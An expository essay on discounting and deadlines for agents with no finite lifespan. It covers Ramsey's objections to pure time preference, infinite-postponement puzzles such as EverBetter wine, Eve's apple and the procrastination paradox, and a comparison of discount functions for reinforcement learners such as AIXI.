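# Time-bound goals and discounting in agents without a finite lifespan

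## What it means to have no lifespan, and why anyone prefers sooner to later

An undying agent is one whose existence has no scheduled or biological end. Some are real, such as a corporation or a foundation with a perpetual charter. Others, such as a person who never grows old, exist only in thought experiments and economic models. Mortals have a reason to get things done by a certain date, since they may not be around afterwards. An undying agent lacks that reason or has it in a weaker form. Whether it ever has reason to hurry depends on what "no lifespan" rules out, and on why anyone, mortal or not, wants a benefit sooner rather than later. Economists study that preference as part of intertemporal choice, which *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines as decisions that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times.

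### Three meanings of "immortal"

"Immortal" can mean that an agent does not age, that nothing can destroy it, or that its existence has no scheduled end. An agent can have one of these properties without the others. In a myth cited in Steven Luper's *On Mortality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), Zeus gave Tithonus eternal life but not eternal youth, so Tithonus decays for ever without dying. The hydra, a freshwater polyp about a centimetre long, can die, but not of old age. Its stem cells renew its whole body every few weeks, and its chance of dying stays low instead of rising with age. The demographic studies behind *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* predict that at least 5 per cent of hydra would live past 1,000 years in a laboratory, which matches a constant risk of death of about 0.3 per cent a year. The "perpetual youth" model in economics, which *The Paradox of Doom*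 (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) builds on, similarly assumes that people face the same chance of death in every period, whatever their age.

Companies look more like hydra than like people. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives every corporation "perpetual succession" unless its certificate states a limited duration, and also lets it dissolve itself. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 North American listed companies between 1950 and 2009 and counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. The hazard rate (the chance of loss per unit of time) was roughly the same at every age, and half of any cohort had gone after about ten years. This is a loose definition of death, because mergers and acquisitions made up 45 per cent of the cases and bankruptcies and liquidations only 8 per cent. But even Kongo Gumi, a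 Japanese firm founded in 578 and reputedly the oldest in the world, went into liquidation in 2006.

Donors can choose whether and when a charitable fund ends. Andrew Carnegie set up Carnegie Corporation of New York in perpetuity and wanted its future trustees to have wide latitude. NCFP's *Considering the Question of Perpetuity* (1999) recounts that Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought donors should make sure their philanthropies close soon after they die. Neither kind of fund ages, but a market crash could ruin either. A computer program can be harder to destroy because copies on several machines protect it from any single accident, but it still ends if someone deletes every copy.

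Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2015, John Danaher compares a person's ordinary life with three kinds of endless life. In the first, the person cannot die, even by choice. In the second, the person does not age but can die of injury or perhaps disease. In the third, nothing threatens the person, who can still choose to die. In Danaher's experience, most advocates of life extension want a life that could still end.

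| Agent | Does it age? | Can something outside destroy it? | Has it a scheduled end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Yes | Yes | No date, but a biological limit |
| Tithonus | Yes | No | No |
| Hydra, or an ageless person | Hardly or not at all | Yes | No |
| Listed company | Not measurably | Yes | Only if its certificate sets one |
| Fund on Carnegie's plan | No | Yes | No |
| Fund on Rosenwald's plan | No | Yes | Yes |
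| Program with many copies | No | Only if every copy goes | Only if its operator sets one |
| Person who cannot die | No | No | No |

The term "undying agent" covers every row except the ordinary human and the fund on Rosenwald's plan, provided nobody has set an end date for the company or the program. Tithonus fits awkwardly because he declines but never dies. The term does not imply that the agent will last for ever. Luper calls a thing mortal if it is alive now and will at some point cease to exist. By that test, a company that goes bankrupt in 2090 is mortal today, although nobody can know it. An agent that has to choose now needs a more practical measure, the chance that it will still exist on a given date.

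### Deadlines and discounting

A time-bound goal is one whose worth depends on when the agent reaches it, and a deadline is the date after which reaching it is worth much less or nothing. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* repeats the economist Robert Strotz's example of champagne for a birthday. A bottle that arrives late is worth far less than one that arrives on the day, however long the drinker will live.

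Discounting attaches to delay, whatever the calendar date. A discount function assigns to each delay a weight, which is 1 for a benefit that arrives at once and usually shrinks as the delay grows. In the standard, exponential version, each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant, the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If $u_t$ is the benefit that arrives after $t$ steps, the whole stream is worth

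$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u_t = u_0 + \gamma u_1 + \gamma^2 u_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 units that arrive after 50 steps are worth $100 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 60.5 units, now. Lowering $\gamma$ by only 0.04, to 0.95, reduces their present value nearly eightfold, to about 7.7 units.

The same power gives the share of the discounted value of an endless, constant stream of benefits that comes after step 50. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore places over 92 per cent of that value in the first fifty steps. Its effective horizon, the delay beyond which benefits weigh too little to affect its choices, is short even though its lifespan is unlimited, so it may act as hastily as a mortal would.

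A constant discount factor has an advantage over other discount functions because it keeps an agent's preferences between future dates from changing merely because time passes. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey gave an example in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). If people in 1928 discounted the first fifty years more steeply than later ones, they would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would weigh the same two dates at the higher rate. With a constant rate, both groups would agree. Economists call this time consistency. A time-consistent agent still wants to follow its earlier plan when the time comes, if it has learned nothing new.

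### Four reasons to prefer sooner

None of this explains why $\gamma$ should be below 1. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for the preference for immediate over delayed utility. Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, not because of risk or lost opportunity. Someone with this preference might take 99 units today over a guaranteed 100 tomorrow. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes John Rawls, who allowed that a nearer advantage may count for more because it is more certain, but denied that nearness itself is a reason. The definition of pure time preference doesn't depend on death, so an agent can have it or lack it whether or not the agent is mortal.

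Risk of loss gives an agent a reason to prefer sooner to later even if it has no pure time preference. If there is a chance $h$ at each step that the benefit will be lost, the chance that it survives $t$ steps is $(1-h)^t$, and the agent will weight the benefit by that amount. This is the exponential formula with $\gamma = 1-h$. From the outside, an agent that faces a 1 per cent hazard at each step is indistinguishable from an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.99.

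Only some of these hazards involve the agent's own death. The goods may perish while their owner lives on, or the person who promised them may die first. Ramsey imagined a community that "goes on for ever", and thought the most serious factor he had neglected was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy its savings, which could happen even if the saver cannot die. Growiec and Prettner similarly separate a person's chance $m$ of dying in each period from humanity's chance $M$ of extinction. A selfish person weighs consumption $t$ periods away by $(1-m)^t(1-M)^t$ and has no reason to care which of the two hazards strikes. A dynasty that values its descendants' consumption as its own, and whose births exactly replace its deaths, discounts by $M$ alone. Copies arguably protect a program as births protect the dynasty, against failures that strike one machine at a time but not against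 a fault that strikes all of them.

An agent with no fixed lifespan can still face a high risk of being destroyed. If a listed company's half-life is ten years, it has a one in 32 chance of still reporting sales in fifty years. Its chance of surviving any given year is about 0.93, so a board that cared only about benefits the company would survive to receive would discount the far future more steeply than the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ a year.

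Another reason to prefer sooner to later is the opportunity cost of time, which is what an agent gives up elsewhere by spending time on one thing. The simplest case is money. Ramsey observed that anyone who can borrow or lend at a rate $r$ must be equally pleased with £1 now and £$(1+r)$ in a year. This holds however patient they are about enjoyment itself. An argument that Ramsey credits to John Maynard Keynes shows why opportunity cost need not vanish for an agent with endless time, even though the agent can still do later whatever it postpones.

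The argument concerns a community that lives for ever, gives every date equal weight, and saves in order to approach "bliss", the highest rate of enjoyment it can attain. Ramsey illustrates the result with a family that has £500 a year, spends £200 and saves £300. On his made-up scale the family now enjoys 3 units a year and bliss is 8. If it saves £1 less this year, it arrives at every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. It therefore has 1/300 of a year less at 8 and 1/300 of a year more at 3, a loss of 5/300, or 1/60 of a unit. An extra pound of spending today is worth it only if it brings at least that much enjoyment. The family never makes up the delay, although it has for ever in which to do so. (The argument does need a ceiling on enjoyment. Without one there is no gap of 5 units to lose.)

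An opportunity may also close, as when an offer lapses or the birthday passes. This is temporal scarcity, a limit on the time in which an agent can take a particular opportunity, and it applies even to agents whose own time is unlimited. It creates a different kind of urgency from discounting. If the deadline is Friday, an agent with $\gamma = 1$ may be indifferent between acting on Monday and on Thursday, yet strongly prefer either to Saturday. When nobody knows the deadline, the agent has to account for the chance that the opportunity will close at each step, so the calculation again involves a hazard.

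### Ramsey's objection

Of the four, only pure time preference has drawn moral censure. When Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, he declined to discount later enjoyments. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". He was less consistent than the first phrase suggests. Later in the same paper he worked out what happens with discounting, and in a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society he had said of the cooling and death of the world that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the public one. The distinction matters for undying agents, which may be single individuals or communities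 of successive generations. An individual that discounts its future disadvantages only its later self. This may be foolish, as Rawls thought, but it is harder to call unjust than discounting by a community, which disadvantages other people.

Economists kept discounting partly because undiscounted sums over an endless future generally diverge. One unit per step for ever and two units per step for ever both add up to infinity, so the totals cannot rank them, whereas with $\gamma = 0.99$ they come to 100 and 200. Economists also could not easily avoid an endless horizon. Partha Dasgupta explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) that a planner who stops at year $T$ must decide what to leave behind in case the world continues, and cannot do so without valuing the years after $T$. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*,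 describe pure time preference as a "compromise" that economists adopted despite long-standing ethical misgivings.

One way round the difficulty is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one plan above another if, from some date onwards, its running total never falls below the other's. This ranks two units above one without discounting. Even so, some problems have no best plan, and the choice of discount rate has consequences that some economists find hard to accept. In a simple model with a 5 per cent return on investment, Dasgupta calculates that a discount rate of 3 per cent a year implies saving 40 per cent of output, while a rate of 0.1 per cent implies saving 98 per cent.

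Ramsey also considered a man with a fixed number of years to live, and found that he saves less than one who lives forever, even if neither discounts at all. If the fixed term is long, the man saves at first and later runs his savings down. A lifespan therefore creates some urgency even without discounting, and an agent without a lifespan lacks that urgency. The question for the nine cases is which of the four reasons to prefer sooner remain when death is not a factor.

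## The wine that improves forever: waiting without a limit

Suppose an undying agent has none of the four reasons to prefer sooner to later. Nothing can destroy the agent or its goods, it has no pure time preference, it has nothing better to do with its time, and none of its opportunities will close. Such an agent loses nothing by waiting for any finite time, but in some choices it may wait forever and end up with nothing.

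### A bottle and two buttons

The philosopher John Pollock described one of these choices in a 1983 article in *Noûs*, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*. An ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever", so whatever day its owner picks, the wine would be better a day later. An owner who keeps waiting for that reason will never taste it.

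If a button works only once and gives $t$ units when pressed at step $t$, an agent at step 10 can take 10 units now or wait one step and take 11. At step 1,000, it can take 1,000 or wait one step and take 1,001. Waiting one more step always adds a unit, so the agent waits at every step. But it then never presses the button and gets 0, which is less than it would have got by pressing at any step from the first onwards.

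This can happen even if the payoff is bounded. Suppose the payoff at step $t$ is instead $1-(1/2)^t$, which is 1/2 at step 1, 3/4 at step 2, and 1,023/1,024 at step 10. Each further wait adds half of what is still missing, so the payoff keeps rising but never reaches 1. At step 10 the agent has less than a thousandth of a unit left to gain and almost a whole unit to lose, yet pressing one step later would still give a higher payoff. Planning to press at a later date always brings the plan's value closer to 1, but a plan of never pressing is worth 0. A series of improvements can therefore lead to the worst outcome, because the value rises with every delay and drops to 0 only if the agent never presses.

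The agent's reasoning has a gap, because waiting at step 10 is worth 11 only if the agent will press at step 11, and an agent that reasons the same way at step 11 won't. If the agent instead foresees its own later choices correctly, it should wait if it will press later and press now if it won't. No pattern of choices fits this rule. An agent that would press at step 50 must expect no later press. But then it would also expect no press after step 51, so it would press at step 51, contradicting its expectation at step 50. An agent that would never press also breaks the rule, because it should press at once. So an agent that waits forever must be wrong, at every step, about what it will do later.

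### A deal in Purgatory

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a crueller version of the story, called "Trumped". Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. After that he will return to Purgatory for ever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, as Donald leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Donald accepts this offer every time, so he spends eternity in Hell.

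If a day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, stopping after $n$ deals is worth $2n-n$, or $n$, the same as the payoff of the growing button. Unlike with the button, Donald spends each day of waiting in Hell, so never stopping is far worse than getting nothing.

Arntzenius and his co-authors think Donald's first mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They add that the story leaves out facts he would need, such as whether God will make another offer after he declines one. They then construct a case in which looking ahead does not help.

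Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that she decides about all of them within an hour. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants to eat as much apple as she can. She is sure that her choice about one piece will not influence her choice about any other. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 37 gives her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has lost the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and loses her place in the Garden.

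An agent that foresaw its own endless delay would have reason to press the button, because pressing it ends the wait. Eve's choice about one piece doesn't change the rest of the series, so she can know exactly how the hour will end and still have the same reason to take the next piece.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve acts rationally throughout. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others, so he should recommend taking his piece. He might think the others are so much like him that his refusal would be evidence that they will refuse too. An evidential decision theorist, who considers what an act indicates as well as what it causes, would treat that as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and his co-authors are causal decision theorists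 and do not. The disagreement matters more for an undying agent than for a committee, because an agent's later selves resemble it more closely than almost anything else does.

On their account, Eve lacks the power to bind herself by committing irrevocably to a plan, such as taking the first million pieces and no more. A resolution she can revise is useless, because after a million pieces she will have the same reason to take the next one as she had before. They conclude that agents in such cases are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

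Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. He gives Eve's pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and sets the loss of the Garden at 10, so she ends up with −9 if she takes every piece and 0 if she refuses them all. The defence relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, which holds that a bad result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a theory of decision. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision. Her success in that decision does not excuse the theory's bad advice to an Eve who cannot bind herself. Omniscience would also help agents, but nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to those who lack it.

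Meacham concedes that a theory would not be at fault if no rule could save an agent without the agent binding itself, but he offers a rule that can, "cohesive decision theory". The agent considers complete strategies, each of which fixes what to do in every decision it might face, and scores them by its initial beliefs and values. It then follows the strategy with the highest score, as if it had bound itself at the start. If no strategy scores highest, Meacham allows any whose score is close enough to the upper limit, or high enough if there is no limit. This permits Eve to stop at some point but does not require her to.

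Because such a rule exists, it is hard to blame Eve's ruin entirely on her inability to bind herself. But the rule has a drawback when an agent doubts that it will keep to its strategy. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so under the cohesive rule she should go.

### Leaving it to a successor

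An agent can also put off a goal forever when the payoff never grows. AI researchers found this problem while studying agents that rewrite themselves or build successors. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that could work out in advance everything its successor would do would not have built a smarter one. It has to rely on a general argument that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. In formal logic this argument leads to inconsistency, a difficulty they call the Löbian obstacle.

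Some ways round the obstacle lead to the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an endless line of agents, one for each step, all want somebody to press a button at least once. Each agent gets 1 unit if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Each follows the rule "press, unless you can prove that a later agent will". The first agent reasons that the second either will press or will have proved that a later agent will. It trusts the second agent's proofs, so it concludes that somebody will press in either case, and it waits. Every other agent reasons the same way about the next one, so nobody presses. If the line had a last agent, that agent would press because it had nobody to rely on, and all the others would have been right to wait.

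Arntzenius and his co-authors describe a similar case. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. They think Fred was irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that made the 1s more likely, but didn't. If he couldn't have, they think none of his decisions was irrational.

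*Vingean Reflection*, a report on a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Marcello's Waterfall, a design for agents that rely on proofs. It gets past the Löbian obstacle but postpones its goal forever. Two alternatives, Model Polymorphism and the Consistency Waterfall, avoid both problems, but neither satisfied the participants. Waterfall designs have to modify themselves at each step so that their earlier selves can trust them. An agent built on Model Polymorphism trusts an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one, so it cannot save effort by doing what the copy has just worked out.

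Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turn from proofs to probabilities. Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. This is close to Meacham's cohesive rule. They prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, if its results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They call the result unsatisfying, because a single calculation at the start leaves no later self to trust. It also doesn't determine when the agent should press the growing button, because the agent has to pick the policy with the highest expected utility, and there is no highest among policies for that button.

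### When a best moment exists

Discounting is the obvious way to give the wait an end. If the button pays $f(t)$ at step $t$, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ gains by waiting one more step only if

$$\gamma f(t+1) > f(t).$$

For the button that pays $t$, this becomes $\gamma(t+1) > t$, or

$$t < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the right-hand side is 99. At step 98 the agent compares 98 units now with $0.99 \times 99 = 98.01$, and waits. At step 99 it compares 99 with $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, and is indifferent. At step 100 it compares 100 with 99.99, and presses. Discounted to the start, the reward for pressing at step $t$ is worth $t \times 0.99^t$, which is about 36.6 units at steps 99 and 100, 26.8 at step 200, and 3.3 at step 500. Because exponential discounting is time-consistent, the agent still agrees with this plan when it reaches step 99, whereas an agent whose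 planning window moves forward with it may never collect.

| Payoff at step $t$ | Best step without discounting | Best step with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | None | 99 and 100 |
| $1-(1/2)^t$ | None | 6 |
| $2^t$ | None | None |

If the payoff has a ceiling, any discount factor below 1 eventually makes the agent stop waiting, because the discounted value must shrink towards 0. The same is true of the button whose payoff is $t$, because each step adds a smaller proportion than the last. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a payoff of $2^t$ has a discounted value of $1.98^t$, which nearly doubles at every step, so the agent still waits for ever. It would also keep waiting if the payoff grew by only 2 per cent a step for ever, because $1.02 \times 0.99$ is slightly more than 1. This holds whether the factor represents impatience or a constant chance that the bottle breaks.

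Even where discounting works, it sets the date only by changing what the agent wants. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the best steps for the first button would be 999 and 1,000. An agent that is indifferent to delay has no reason to adopt either discount factor, and if it adopts one just to make itself stop, it has chosen an arbitrary date indirectly.

### Cut-offs, coins and commitments

The agent could instead choose the date directly. For the button with a ceiling of 1, a cut-off at step 10 gives up less than a thousandth of a unit, which few people would mind. For the button that yields $t$, every cut-off yields one unit less than the next. Arntzenius and his co-authors draw the same contrast with an example in which God offers to let someone live for any finite time they name. "Pick a large number" is useful advice if the value of a longer life levels off, but if each year is worth as much as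 the last, all anyone can say is that a longer life is always better.

A cut-off can also be a standard for what is good enough. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) applies this idea to an agent that can, at each step $n$, either produce $n$ units of value and nothing afterwards, or postpone. A theory that accepts any sufficiently large amount permits the agent to stop once that amount is available, but it also permits the agent to postpone at every step, since at least as much will be available later. *Infinity in ethics* describes a remedy, which is to judge whole strategies instead of single acts. Every strategy that produces enough value is then acceptable, and always postponing is not, because it produces no value. It remains an open question whether an act can be right because of the strategy it belongs to when a different act would have better consequences.

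Pollock's *Against Optimality* similarly argues that agents should choose plans, and that searching for the best plan is hopeless outside toy problems. If an office robot has a good plan for delivering a document, one can nearly always construct a better competing plan by taking a worse delivery route and adding an unrelated useful errand. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock 2005) accordingly treats decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target. On this view, the wine's owner doesn't need to find the best day to drink it, but an owner who changed plans whenever a better one turned up would still postpone opening the bottle every day and never drink it.

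The agent could also choose the date at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin each time the payoff reaches a new power of two, and presses when the coin lands heads. It gets 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility contributes 1 to the expected payoff, so the expectation is infinite, and the agent presses eventually with probability 1. But half the time it collects only 2 units, and seven times in eight it collects 8 or fewer. A rule that waits one step longer after heads would always pay one unit more, although its expectation is also infinite. And an agent that has just tossed heads at step 8 can still see that step 9 pays better, so the toss gives it no new reason to press at step 8.

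Only a binding commitment stops the agent from reconsidering. The agent must still choose a date to commit to, and since no date is best, the choice will be arbitrary. The commitment must also be very strong in a case like Eve's. If she has even an independent one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, she will accept infinitely many with probability 1. With the button, the same weakness would help the agent. A one in ten million chance of pressing by accident at each step makes an eventual press certain, after ten million steps on average. The agent can therefore expect 10 million units, whereas an agent that never slips gets nothing.

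With the wine and the growing button, this trap requires an endless series of chances to postpone, a payoff that keeps growing faster than the agent discounts it, and nothing that ends the wait. A mortal owner who knew which day would be the last would drink the wine then. Endless life is not enough to cause the trap, since an immortal owner of ordinary wine would drink it at its peak. It isn't necessary either, since Eve loses the Garden within an hour, and the version in *Infinity in ethics* works equally well if each agent dies and another takes its place.

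## A learning machine with no last step: the discounting models compared

A reinforcement learner is a program that takes an action at each step, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. If nobody ever stops the program and nothing outside can destroy it, its total reward is usually infinite, so its designer can't use total reward as the goal. The designer has to choose how much weight to give the reward at each future step, and that choice determines how strongly the program favours early rewards over later ones.

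### A choice the theory leaves open

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter faced this problem when he designed AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward between now and some later step. The definition specifies almost everything except how far ahead that step is. Hutter was unsure whether this choice matters little, as long as the horizon is long enough, or is a central problem for any machine that plans.

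If the machine had a known lifespan of $m$ steps, the designer could make $m$ the last step that counts. For an endless machine, finding the best plan for a lifespan of $m$ and then letting $m$ grow without limit can fail. Suppose that $n$ days of work entitle the machine to $n^2$ days of holiday, and that only holidays bring reward, at one unit a day. With a lifespan of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the lifespan, the later the holiday starts, so in the limit the machine works forever and gets no reward. If it had repeatedly worked for two days and rested for four, it would have collected a reward on two days out of three. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses the slogan "Immortal agents are lazy" for failures of this kind, although the agent in this example never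 stops working.

### Seven sets of weights

The alternative is to keep the endless future and give its steps unequal weight. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) presents a general model in which the weight on a reward can depend on both the step $t$ at which it arrives and the agent's present age $k$. Economists usually let it depend only on the delay, $t-k$.

Comparing discount functions requires a definite measure of the effective horizon. Hutter uses the shortest delay beyond which no more than half of the remaining weight lies. For exponential discounting this is $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, or about 14 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 69 steps when it is 0.99. This horizon is counted in steps, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the discount factor belongs to the objective and is separate from the physical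 interval between samples. A robot that acts ten times a second with $\gamma=0.99$ places half its weight on about the next seven seconds. If an engineer doubles the number of actions per second without changing $\gamma$, that period shrinks to about three and a half seconds.

| Model | Weight at age $k$ on a reward at step $t$ | Effective horizon at age $k$ | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
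| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | Half the steps left before $m$ | Yes |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the next $H$ steps, counting the present one, then 0 | $H/2$ | No, if $H$ is 2 or more |
| Exponential | $\gamma^{t-k}$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | None, as the total weight is infinite | No |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, $\beta\gamma^{t-k}$ later | Close to the exponential one if $\gamma$ is near 1 | No |
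| Power (quadratic version) | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $k$ | Yes |
| Universal | $2^{-K(t)}$ | Grows faster than any computable function | Yes |

A fixed lifetime gives an artificial deadline to a machine that runs forever. The machine gives equal weight to every step up to $m$, and after $m$ it has no preferences, although it is still running. A moving horizon avoids this because it always covers the same number of steps ahead of the current one. Chess programs that search a set number of moves ahead work this way.

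Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then flatten out, with the parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) setting how steeply they fall. They often fit the choices of people and animals better than exponential weights do, and an agent that does not know how dangerous its surroundings are can also arrive at them. Lattimore and Hutter mention that people commonly prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have \$100 at once than \$110 the next day. With $\kappa=1$ per day, the \$110 is at first worth $110/32$, or 3.4, and the \$100 is worth $100/31$, or 3.2. Thirty days later they are worth 55 and 100. The simple hyperbolic formula gives an infinite total weight, so no finite delay contains half of it. Raising $1+\kappa t$, where $t$ is the delay, to a power slightly above 1 makes the total finite.

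The quasi-hyperbolic function, which economists took from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak's 1968 work, gives an immediate reward full weight. It discounts all later rewards exponentially and also multiplies them by $\beta$ (beta), a number below 1. With $\beta=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.99$ a day, the person choosing between the two sums again plans to wait for the \$110. On day 30, however, \$110 a day later is worth only $0.7\times0.99\times110$, or about \$76, so the person takes the \$100.

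Power discounting gives each time step a fixed weight, whatever the agent's age. In the quadratic version that Hutter recommends, the weights from step $k$ onwards add up to $1/k$, and those from step $2k$ onwards add up to $1/(2k)$, half as much. The effective horizon therefore equals the agent's age. Hutter likes this because the designer need not pick a timescale in advance, and he compares it with people, who at the age of $k$ years seldom plan for more than about the next $k$. However, the horizon depends on where the count starts, so an agent restarted with its step counter at 1 would become short-sighted again.

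Hutter's universal discount gives more weight to step $t$ when $K(t)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $t$, is smaller. Step 1,000,000 may count for far more than a nearby step whose digits follow no pattern. This is an odd way to model patience, and no program can calculate $K(t)$ for every $t$. The discount's appeal is theoretical. Up to a constant factor, its weights shrink more slowly than those of any discount function a program could compute, so a designer who wants a more impatient machine can get one by scaling down the later rewards.

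The question Hutter left open has not been resolved. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves its main results for exponential discounting and extends them to other time-consistent weights only if these shrink faster than some exponential sequence. Power discounting does not meet this condition.

### Keeping to a plan

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which weights make an agent time-consistent, so that it keeps to its earlier plans. Write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent of age $k$ puts on a reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

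$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad\text{for all } t \ge k.$$

As the agent ages, it may scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but it must keep their proportions the same. Scaling doesn't change which plans the agent prefers, because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same amount. If the proportion between the weights on two dates does change, there is always a pair of rewards, one on each date, such that the younger agent prefers one and the older agent prefers the other.

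The economist Robert Strotz had proved a narrower result in 1955, that among weights that depend only on delay, only exponential ones are time-consistent. This follows from the general condition. Let $D(n)$ be the weight on a reward $n$ steps away. A reward that is $n+1$ steps away at age 1 is $n$ steps away at age 2, so the condition requires $D(n)=\alpha_2 D(n+1)$ for every $n$. Each further step of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same constant, $1/\alpha_2$, which is the discount factor $\gamma$.

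Power discounting falls outside Strotz's result because its weights depend on the date. Suppose an agent with quadratic weights can take 1 unit at once or 2 units ten steps later. At age 10, the later reward has only 26 per cent of the weight of the immediate one, so the agent takes the 1 unit. At age 100 the figure is 83 per cent, so the agent waits. It first prefers to wait at age 24. Its preferences are still consistent over time, because at age 10 it already knew that it would wait at age 100 and thought that it should.

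An exponential agent can change its mind if its discount factor changes. Gan, Hennes and colleagues, in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, give an example in which the agent can have 100 units at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 it uses a factor of 0.95, values the two rewards at 85.7 and 89.6, and plans to wait for the larger. At step 1 its factor has fallen to 0.75, so it values them at 56.3 and 46.4 and abandons the plan. A factor that rose with age could also make the agent change its plans, if the young agent applied its low factor to the whole future.

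Non-exponential preferences also don't always lead to a reversal. Someone may want \$100 now over \$120 next week, yet be willing to wait the extra week if both payments are a year away. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that this person holds both preferences today and has reversed neither. A reversal follows only if, a year later, the person treats the two payments as they would treat payments at those delays today. Economists call this assumption invariance. When experimenters brought people back to choose again, a substantial number violated it. Power discounting also violates it, which is how an agent can become more patient without changing its plans.

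### A reward that is always one step away

A moving horizon can cause a worse problem than a single change of mind. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The agent's horizon is $H=2$, so it counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later steps.

At step 1, the agent compares collecting 1/2 now with collecting 2/3 at step 2, and it waits, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2, its horizon now includes step 3, where it could collect 3/4, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything.

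This agent falls into the same trap as the owner of the ever-improving wine, but it does so while looking only one step ahead, whereas the owner did so through unlimited patience. An exponential agent with $\gamma=0.99$ does well in the same environment. At step 8 it compares 8/9 now, or about 0.889, with $0.99\times 9/10$, or 0.891, and waits. At step 9 it compares 9/10 with $0.99\times 10/11$, which is also 9/10, so it may collect at step 9 or step 10, the same two dates it would have chosen at the start.

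An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for that. It can treat its selves at different steps as players in a game, where each self chooses one action and expects later selves to follow their own weights. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now, which it values at 8, or continue. If it continues, the plan it likes best is worth 9, but its next self will prefer a different plan that the present self values at only 5, so the agent should take the reward now.

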